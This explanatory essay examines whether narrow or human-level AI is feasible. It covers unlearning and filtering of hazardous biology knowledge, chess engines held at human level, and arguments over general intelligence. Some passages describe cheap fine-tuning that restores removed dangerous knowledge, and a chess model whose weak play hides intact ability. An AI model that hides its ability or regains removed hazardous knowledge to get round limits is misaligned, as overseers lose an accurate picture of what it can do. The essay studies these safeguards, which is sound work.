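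Confining knowledge is harder once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move a trained model's knowledge of hazardous biology into removable parts. After those parts were deleted, the rest of the network still held between 30.5 and 36.6 points' worth of that knowledge, as measured by WMDP-Bio. Removing the remainder required a separate cleanup step.

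### Do these methods work on larger models?

The evidence from 2026 is encouraging about keeping knowledge out of larger models, but less encouraging about how hard that knowledge is to put back. Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data fell further behind ordinary models in the missing fields, but stayed close to them elsewhere. The removable modules followed the same pattern. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger models learn more that is specific to each field and so lose more when that field is missing.

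Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing pieces of a protein's sequence instead of missing words. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. Most of the loss was on proteins from one family of viruses, and some families showed almost none.

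It was also cheap to reverse, since further training restored even the largest model's lost performance for about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data. A narrow model also isn't necessarily safe, because a protein model that can't hold a conversation may still help someone design a dangerous virus.

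Results differ on whether relearning is easier in larger models. As Rathi and Radford's models grew, relearning took a smaller share of the original training effort, and unlearning weakened faster than filtering. The larger protein models, by contrast, needed a larger share of the training data to relearn how to predict viral sequences. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether periodic updates that use the unwanted text during training can make a field harder to learn later.

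All these models are far smaller than the best commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might learn a subject from the few documents that slip through a filter. The trend up to 5 billion parameters is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't rule this out.

### Facts are easier to exclude than skills

Filtering works best on precise facts. The correct dose of a rare drug appears in only a few documents, and a model trained without them is unlikely to get the dose right. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for biology but has had mixed results for toxic language, which requires no precise knowledge. Some models trained on less toxic text were easier to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise such behaviour to avoid it.

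Skills such as planning are probably even harder to exclude. Recipes, travel guides, mathematical proofs and detective novels all show people working out what to do and in what order. If a filter removed only books about planning, a model could still learn to plan almost as well from the remaining text, while removing every example of planning would leave very little text to train on.

The experiments above removed subjects and languages, not planning, but they show how much learning carries over from one kind of material to another. In the digit experiment, the researchers also trained a network on only half the digits. It could rebuild the other half with little error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Roland and colleagues found a similar result with children's stories. A model that had never read a story labelled as being about a deadline predicted such stories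 as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. It had learned grammar and storytelling from the other stories.

The same problem affects fields that depend on a general skill. A developer could remove every paper on cybersecurity and still have a model that finds security flaws, because finding flaws is part of being a good programmer. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects text related to medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would detect text that improves medical ability. Some of that text may not mention medicine. Roland and colleagues think that if a wanted and an unwanted ability overlap enough, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

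### A model that can look things up

Even when a filter removes facts from the training data, the model may still be able to use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked each question once on its own and once with the relevant summary attached. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. Shilov and colleagues expect selective masking to have the same weakness.

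This matters more as developers connect models to search engines and document collections. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupted the model's use of biological text even when that text contained the answer. Developers can therefore combine it with filtering, although the combination didn't withstand every attack O'Brien and colleagues tried.

They fairly point out that a person with the same search engine could look up the information directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a difficult project, where the model would mainly help by combining many documents, spotting mistakes and suggesting the next step.

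A company that runs the model on its own computers can also control which documents the model reads and give sensitive ones only to trusted users. Rathi and Radford add that a model working from unfamiliar material would have to reason at length, which gives monitoring software more chances to notice what the model is doing. Neither safeguard is reliable for an open-weight model, because the user controls the software around it.

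### How narrow can subtraction make a model?

Subtraction can produce a general model with real gaps in its factual knowledge. This partly supports the claim that narrow AI is feasible, since developers can limit a model's range before training with only a modest loss in its other abilities. The gaps are most reliable when the developer keeps the parameters private and controls what the model can read.

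But a model that lacks some abilities is still general. Every experiment described here counted keeping the other abilities as a success, and a model that knows no virology can still do accounting, write software and learn a new board game from its rules. To turn it into a specialist in reading invoices by removing abilities, a developer would have to list and label nearly everything else the model might learn.

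The number of removable subjects can grow. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from four to 20 in a model trained on children's stories, removal became only slightly less effective. But the 20 topics made up only a fifth of the training text, and the model still learned to write stories from the rest. Removal works least well on the skills a model would need for almost any new task, and taking out one subject doesn't limit how good the model becomes at the others.

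## Can a system be held at about human level?

The other half of the feasibility claim is that engineers can hold a system at roughly human level. Chess is the best place to look for such a system, because players have numerical ratings and computers have been far stronger than any person since about 2005. Ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% over many games.

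### Learning from players of one level

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks that play chess like people at nine different levels. An ordinary chess engine looks for the best move, but Maia predicts the move that a person at a given level would make, good or bad. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, from 1100–1199 for the weakest to 1900–1999 for the strongest. The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating was then 1525.

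The main measure is move-matching accuracy, which is how often the model's most likely move in a position from a real game is the one the person played. Researchers left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The weakest network matched up to 50.8% of moves and the strongest up to 52.9%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the highest possible accuracy for amateur games is far below 100%, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

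Each network was best at predicting the moves of players at or slightly above its own level, and its accuracy fell for players rated further from that level. Maia also predicted the exact move in more than a quarter of terrible blunders, such as giving away a queen, according to CSSLab (2020), the research group behind it.

Maia also does no search. Before moving, most strong chess programs work through possible moves, the opponent's replies, and the positions that follow. Maia picks a move from the current position alone. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search of 10 simulated continuations, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the search found better moves than the players had.

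The older way to make a human-level opponent is to take a superhuman engine and limit how many moves ahead it can look. This weakens the engine but doesn't make it play more like a human. Versions of Stockfish limited in this way matched only 33% to 41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players'. A weakened engine may therefore win as often as a club player while making different mistakes. That matters to someone who wants a realistic opponent, but the feasibility claim is only about level, so a human-level engine counts as a success whether or not its mistakes are humanlike.

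Later systems imitate people more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all of these systems on the same 884,049 positions.

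| System | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The Maia engine can now target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600, according to the Maia Chess website. The approach also works in Go. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes a single model that predicts moves for players of different ranks.

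These systems show that engineers can build a strong, narrow system that plays at about a chosen human level. But chess is unusually well suited to this because it has billions of recorded games and a reliable rating for every player. Few professions have anything similar. A hospital that wanted a system as good as a typical junior doctor would need records of what a great many junior doctors decided, including their mistakes, which it probably wouldn't want the system to copy.

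### Why a copy can beat the people it copies

Even Maia doesn't stay exactly at its target. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each of the original networks plays above the rating of the people it learned from. They compare playing against the weakest network to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

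Suppose three judges each give the right answer 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. With five such judges, the figure rises to about 68%. The gain disappears if the judges always make the same mistakes. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than one judge.

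In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how far this effect can take a chess model. They trained three models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received only written lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board, and forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model chooses something other than its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, it chooses each move with the probability it predicted. Close to zero, it almost always chooses the most likely move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest are split evenly between six bad ones. A model that chooses moves in these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always chooses the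 most common move finds it every time.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A player rated 1000 would score only about 5% against an opponent rated 1500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that exactly copies the mixture of players it was trained on can't outperform the best of them, so the low temperature is essential. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, presumably those where a single blunder can lose the game. This is consistent with the finding that the weakest and strongest of the original Maia networks chose the same move in 65% of positions.

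Averaging has limits, however. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed 1500, which the team links to a lack of diversity in its training games. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that most players share. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, a model that always makes the most common move will fall into it every time. This way of surpassing human examples therefore seems manageable. A developer who wants a 1500-rated opponent can train on somewhat weaker players, or raise the temperature, and measure the result.

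### Learning without human examples

A system that learns by playing against itself has no human examples to limit it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, began with only the rules and random play. For each position, its network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search then explored those moves and usually chose a better one than the network would have picked alone. The program played games against itself this way, then adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

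Nothing in this process slows improvement at the level of a good amateur or a world champion, because it involves no comparison with either. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, uses the same method for chess, and the Maia team adapted its design. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Each Maia network learned from the same number of human games and stayed within the human range. The comparison isn't exact, because Leela also searches when it plays, but it suggests that the source of the moves matters far more than their number.

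Self-play works in chess and Go because the rules determine who won. There is no such rule for judging a condolence letter, but developers can use a similar approach wherever a computer can check an answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Training on human text need not limit a language model to human level, because reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers, whether or not a person would have found them. With this kind of training, OpenAI's o3 outperformed the contest strategy its own engineers had designed.

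Even a language model trained only to predict text could exceed human level, because predicting a text well can take more skill than writing it. A textbook author, for example, can do a long multiplication with a calculator and copy down the answer, but a model predicting the digits must do the calculation itself or find a shortcut.

### Searching for longer

Search can also raise a finished system's level without any further training. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero with and without it:

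| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 | 3,144 |
| The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without searching ahead, the same network was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui, but with search it was far stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol. By the usual formula, a gap of 2,130 rating points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That prediction is too extreme to check, but the difference in strength is clearly enormous.

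Forbidding search therefore limits a system strongly, but a developer can get around much of that limit during training. Monroe and colleagues trained a network called Leela-CF on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network learned to choose, without search, many of the moves that Leela had needed search to find. It reached a rating of 2374 without search, and 2466 when it also evaluated the position after each legal move. These ratings come from a tournament between programs, so they aren't directly comparable with Lichess ratings. Maia stays at human level without search only because it learned from people's moves.

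A small amount of search can also help a system match human players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a chess system called Allie on human games, then let it search longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. It ran an average of only 50 simulations per move. In an online trial, several versions of Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The version with this variable search came within an average of 49 rating points of its opponents, whose ratings ranged from 1000 to 2600. With a 49-point gap, the stronger player can expect about 57% of the score. A developer can set the amount of search to match a person or increase it.

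### Is human level a natural stopping point?

AI might still tend to settle at human level if the last steps towards it were especially hard. To examine this, the research group AI Impacts measured how long AI took to progress from the level of beginners or untrained people to that of the best or most highly trained people in several tasks. Chess took roughly 50 years and Go about 30. In ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph, AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

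The long crossings offer some hope for a period of human-level AI. For decades, chess programs were better than some people and worse than others, and the same could happen in other fields. But the programs kept improving after they passed the best players. The sample is also biased because it includes only tasks where AI has finished crossing, which leaves out those that have proved hardest. And since developers were trying to build the strongest systems they could, we can't tell from the figures whether someone could have stopped partway if they had wanted to.

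The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the human level of intelligence isn't special. Evolution didn't select for the greatest possible intelligence. Our ancestors became clever enough to start a technological civilisation, which then developed much faster than biology could. Bostrom therefore suspects that we are closer to the least intelligent species capable of starting one than to the most intelligent species possible.

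He also compares the hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at no more than about 120 metres per second, and light in a cable is more than a million times faster. Computers also don't have to fit inside a skull, as brains do, and can fill a warehouse. These differences make it unlikely that computers have the same limits as our brains, though they don't prove that a machine can think better than a person, because a processor's cycle isn't equivalent to a neuron's firing.

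This argument needs two qualifications. First, people already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and reading clear print aloud leaves little room for improvement. Second, learning from human data can limit a system's ability regardless of hardware, as the Maia models show. AI might stay near human level in a field for years if it could learn only from people and nobody could check answers automatically. But that limit would come from the available training methods, and a new method could remove it.

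### Limits on computation

If nothing else stops a system at human level, its developer has to. One option is to use a smaller network or end training early. In a game such as chess, the developer can test the system regularly and stop when it reaches the desired rating. It is harder to set the level in advance by fixing the amount of computation, because better designs achieve more with the same amount. Leela-CF, which plays without search, was rated 75 points higher than an earlier searchless model with 270 million parameters, while using about 1/56 of the computation per move. A limit that kept the older design at a given level would not keep the newer one there.

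A general-purpose model is also hard to hold at human level because its abilities are so uneven. GPT-5, for example, was strong at mathematics but couldn't store long-term memories. Training it less might have brought its mathematics down to the level of an average adult, but would also have made it worse at other things, some of which were already below that level. No single amount of training would make such a model human-level at everything. "Human level" is therefore a practical target for a chess program or a system that reads X-rays, but a much vaguer one for a general assistant.

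Developers can also limit the computation that a finished system uses for each answer. Lichess does this with its computer opponents, which are weakened versions of Stockfish. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured three settings at ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140, all well within the human range. The limit is reliable because Lichess runs the program, but anyone who downloads Stockfish can remove the limit immediately.

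Limiting each answer also doesn't limit what a user can achieve with many answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, produced much better proofs when it repeatedly judged and revised its own work. A company that wanted to hold its model at a certain level would have to limit the total work the model does on a problem, but customers could still split the problem between several accounts. Legal caps on computation are meant to restrict developers instead of users.

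### Playing badly and knowing less

Setting a system to a low level doesn't necessarily remove its ability. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the chess model Maia-2 when it plays like a weak player. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blundered at its lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece was under threat, from the network's internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed between settings. When the model played as a beginner, it still represented threats but often failed to act on them.

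Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move and contains about 8% of its parameters. At the lowest settings, the model then found the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. A new layer trained only on activity from the highest setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest settings.

These numbers make the hidden ability look somewhat larger than it is. The researchers chose positions that the model could already solve at a high setting, and they trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts. A layer trained on one concept generally did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so none of them made Maia-2 a stronger player overall. The experiment still shows that a system's weak performance can be a poor guide to what it could do after a small change, though it doesn't show that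 a language model told to act like a novice works in the same way.

The original Maia networks might be safer in this respect, because each learned only from players of a single level. This is like never teaching a model about viruses, rather than training it to refuse questions about them. But the gap of up to 500 points in *Transcendence* suggests that even training on a single level wouldn't fix a system's level exactly.

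### Intelligence-bounded systems

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI safety specialists. One is "intelligence-bounded (capability-scoped) systems", whose developers deliberately limit their ability within a field. The document borrows Aguirre's scheme of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends research on limiting each.

The entry on intelligence is a single line that names a goal but proposes no method and cites no research, whereas the entry on limiting generality cites work on unlearning. This difference seems to reflect the field fairly. Researchers have tried many ways to remove a subject from a model, but outside games they have done much less work on keeping a model at a chosen level of ability within a subject.

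The scheme also implies that a limit on level is often unnecessary. One of its examples is a future self-driving car that drives better than any person. The *Singapore Consensus* rates the risk of such a car escaping human control as negligible, because it can do nothing but drive. If narrowness already keeps the risk that low, making the car drive only as well as an average person would cause accidents for little benefit. A limit on level makes more sense for abilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as finding security flaws, or for systems that are already general.

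A milder version is to use a weaker model for most work and a stronger one only where it is needed, as a company might do anyway to save money. This limits what can go wrong in each job, although the weaker model may still be far better than people at some things.

### Speed and copies

A system that performed every task only as well as a person could still do much more work. Suppose a clerk takes an hour to check a contract, and a system makes just as many mistakes but takes a minute. The clerk works 40 hours a week, and the system can run for all 168. One copy of the system would check as many contracts as about 250 clerks, and 100 copies would check as many as about 25,000.

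Copying also removes the need to train each worker. A hospital that wants another radiologist has to find someone who has spent years learning the job. If it already has a system that reads scans as well as a radiologist, it can run another copy as soon as it has a computer for it. Hardware and electricity still limit the number of copies, and some steps take the same time however fast the worker thinks, such as waiting for cells to grow in a biology experiment.

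Many copies can also reach a higher level than one. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem on only 5% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and a computer can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or more than 99%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because copies of one system tend to fail on the same problems. A thousand human clerks will misread a contract in many different ways, and some of them will probably notice the trap that caught the others. A thousand copies of one system may all miss it.

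To keep a system from having more effect than one person, an operator would therefore have to control its speed and the number of copies as well as its performance. Developers have strong commercial reasons not to, since speed and cheap copies are much of what makes a human-level system worth buying.

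## Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Some argue that narrow AI is the only kind possible because all intelligence is specialised, including ours. If general intelligence doesn't exist, nobody can build a machine that has it, and every AI system will be narrow however good it gets. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, make this case at length.

### Are people specialists?

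People call human intelligence general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, walking over rough ground and reasoning about shapes. A person can also train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people who give them call the range of things humans can do "general" and then conclude that humans are general.

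They argue that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive in the physical world. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for us and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and ordinary software beats him easily. Bats find their way by echolocation, which people can't do nearly as well. They argue that our intelligence feels general to us because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

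The chess example, though, shows only that our level is low. Echolocation is better evidence that our range is narrow, because it is almost entirely outside that range.

Many people learn calculus, contract law and aircraft design, which did nothing for our ancestors, so it is also hard to believe that people are good only at tasks that mattered for survival. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that we adapt extremely well within our range and claim only that we can't reach a high level outside it. But if "high" means as good as the best possible machine, people may be bad at nearly everything, and we would learn very little about how broad their abilities are.

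### Three tests for a definition of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to the usual definitions of AGI. They think a useful definition has to be feasible (someone could in principle build what it describes), internally consistent (anything it calls general really is general) and assessable (researchers can measure progress towards it).

They judge most of the definitions they consider to be inconsistent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described AGI as able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Both definitions limit the system to a human range, and Hassabis's also leaves out physical tasks. OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, appears twice in their table of failures. They list it once as inconsistent, because valuable work is only a subset of all tasks, and again as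 impossible to assess, because the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

The complaint about consistency is mostly about the word "general". A general hospital treats most human illnesses but not sick animals, and nobody thinks its name is a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. They also argue that believing humans to be general encourages researchers to copy humans, which they consider too modest an aim. That may be good advice for researchers, but it isn't a reason to think a machine with a human range of abilities is impossible.

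The charge of infeasibility is more serious. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition requiring a system to be good at everything a computer could do conflicts with a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published a version of the no free lunch theorem for learning from labelled examples in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that every learning method has the same average accuracy on unseen examples if all possible problems count equally. For yes/no questions, that accuracy is 50%.

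Suppose, for example, that a program has to learn which of three kinds of berry (red, green and blue) are edible. Each kind is either edible or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. The program learns the right answers for red and green and has to guess whether blue berries are edible.

Two programs guess blue from red and green. When red and green are the same, the "matcher" guesses that blue is the same too, and the "contrarian" guesses that blue is different. When red and green differ, both programs guess yes.

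| Red | Green | Blue (unseen) | Matcher | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Right | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each program is right in four cases out of eight. No program could do better, because whatever it learns about red and green, exactly two rules still fit, one that makes blue edible and one that doesn't. If all eight rules are equally likely, any guess about blue has a 50% chance of being right.

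The result depends completely on that "if". Suppose berries in this forest tend to be alike, so that "all edible" and "none edible" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six rules have a probability of 1/12 each. The matcher is now right with probability

1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3

while the contrarian is right only 1/3 of the time. The matcher has a useful inductive bias, which is an assumption that leads a learning method to prefer some generalisations from its data over others. Every method that learns anything needs a bias of some kind. The theorem shows that no bias helps on average when every rule is equally likely, because then the berries a program has seen tell it nothing about the ones it hasn't.

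Another version of the theorem, which doesn't weight all problems equally, shows that for every learning method there is at least one problem on which it will probably do badly and some other method would do perfectly. This rules out a learner that is best at everything, but the problem a given method fails on may be one that nobody would ever meet.

Both versions of the theorem apply to people as well as machines. A person guessing the colour of the edible berries would also be right half the time if all eight rules were equally likely. Yet people learn medicine, plumbing and several languages. Since the theorem is compatible with such broad learning in humans, it can't by itself rule out equally broad learning in a machine.

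Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of resources. A system with finite energy can spend it on a few tasks or spread it over infinitely many, leaving almost none for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't involve energy. It also assumes that effort spent on one task is useless for the others, which is often false, since learning one subject can make another easier. A general system also wouldn't need to learn infinitely many tasks.

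### Real problems have patterns

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the theorem has no direct relevance to building real systems, because the problems people care about are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. They make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a very short program can print it. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because the program would have to contain nearly the whole string.

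Nearly all possible strings are like a series of coin flips, with no pattern that would let them be shortened much. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average that weights all problems equally therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to find, on which every learner fails. Real data does have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in several real datasets far below the length that random labels would need.

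They then asked whether one kind of network could exploit patterns in very different fields. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into an image in which each pixel stood for one column. They gave these images to a small network of a type designed for photographs, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. That assumption is useless for a table, but the network still did well. A preference for simple solutions could explain almost all of its success.

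Language models are similarly biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to various number sequences, and found that it fell exponentially as the formula behind the sequence got longer. A sequence with a short formula, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, was far more probable than one with a long formula, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, whose parameters were random, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

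A general system could also choose a specialised method for each problem. Suppose it tries 100 million methods on a classification problem and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-back examples. Even with so many methods to choose from, luck would probably inflate the winner's score only slightly. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the chosen method's accuracy on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its score on the held-back ones. Trying 100 million methods would be too slow to be practical, but the calculation shows that the theorem doesn't require a human expert to pick the right method for each field.

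This is a convincing answer to the theorem, but some of the case for specialisation remains. A single learning method can work in many fields even if no single trained network is the best choice for all of them. AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to train separate networks for chess and Go. Goldblum and colleagues also admit that the network design behind today's language models has limits. For example, it does a bounded amount of computation for each input and struggles with some simple problems with a recursive structure.

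### A measure that covers every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues consider infeasible. Informally, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is whatever responds with observations and rewards, such as a game that awards points. The formal version is

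Υ(π) = Σ_{μ in E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits.
- Σ means that the results for all the environments are added up.

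The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for every extra bit of complexity. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about 1/1,000,000, so a perfect score in the 20-bit environment adds about as much as a score of 0.001 in the 10-bit one.

Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter point out that because the measure doesn't weight all environments equally, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it.

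Narrow systems do very badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, would collect a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

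Nobody can work out an agent's exact score on this measure, because no computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the score but acknowledged that building a practical test isn't straightforward. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language used, and changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be small for highly intelligent machines, but they had no elegant solution.

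The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for this formula. Anyone who doubts that simple environments deserve so much more weight could choose different weights and get a different ranking.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They are right that no such system could get a perfect score. The agent that would get one, which Hutter named AIXI, considers every possible environment and every possible future before each action, and no computer could run it. But the measure is a scale, so a person can be far from universal and still be much more general than Deep Blue.

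They also write that Legg and Hutter prefer the term "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". Legg and Hutter use those words to describe the habit of calling a machine intelligent only when it resembles a human. Elsewhere, though, Legg and Hutter give some support to the claim that human intelligence is limited. They call the human brain "quite specialised" for handling information from our senses and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, a question they thought only experiments could settle.

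### Intelligence as fast learning

Goldfeder and colleagues like François Chollet's definition of intelligence best. In a 2019 paper they quote, Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and how far the tasks differ from that practice.

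Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and both learn to play chess as well as a good club player, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the one that needed 1,000 games is more intelligent, at least for chess. The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 applies a similar idea by rewarding efficiency.

Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, and they also reject his view that researchers should measure progress against humans. Otherwise, their proposal is close to his. They want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Researchers would judge it by how quickly it learns.

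Speed of adaptation is easier to measure than ability at everything, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Suppose one system learns a card game in an hour and a language in a year, while another takes a day for the game and a month for the language. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much weight each task gets. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the choice to tasks with "utility" but don't define the word.

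They have views about how to build such a system as well. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the structure of the data without people labelling it, and world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan. They doubt that language models are enough, because a model that writes one fragment at a time can make mistakes that build up. In a lecture they cite, LeCun put the chance that a whole answer is correct at

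(1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. With a 1% chance of error, an answer of 100 steps would be right only about 37% of the time. But this assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Current models often check and revise their work, and the best of them complete some tasks that take skilled people many hours, so the formula is a poor guide to how they perform.

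### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun and Hassabis quarrelled publicly over this in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

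Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem matters in practice, and that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he said generality is about what a system could learn in principle. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate versions of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. He said they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

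LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about what chess shows. LeCun said people "suck" at it because they lack the memory to explore many possible continuations. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

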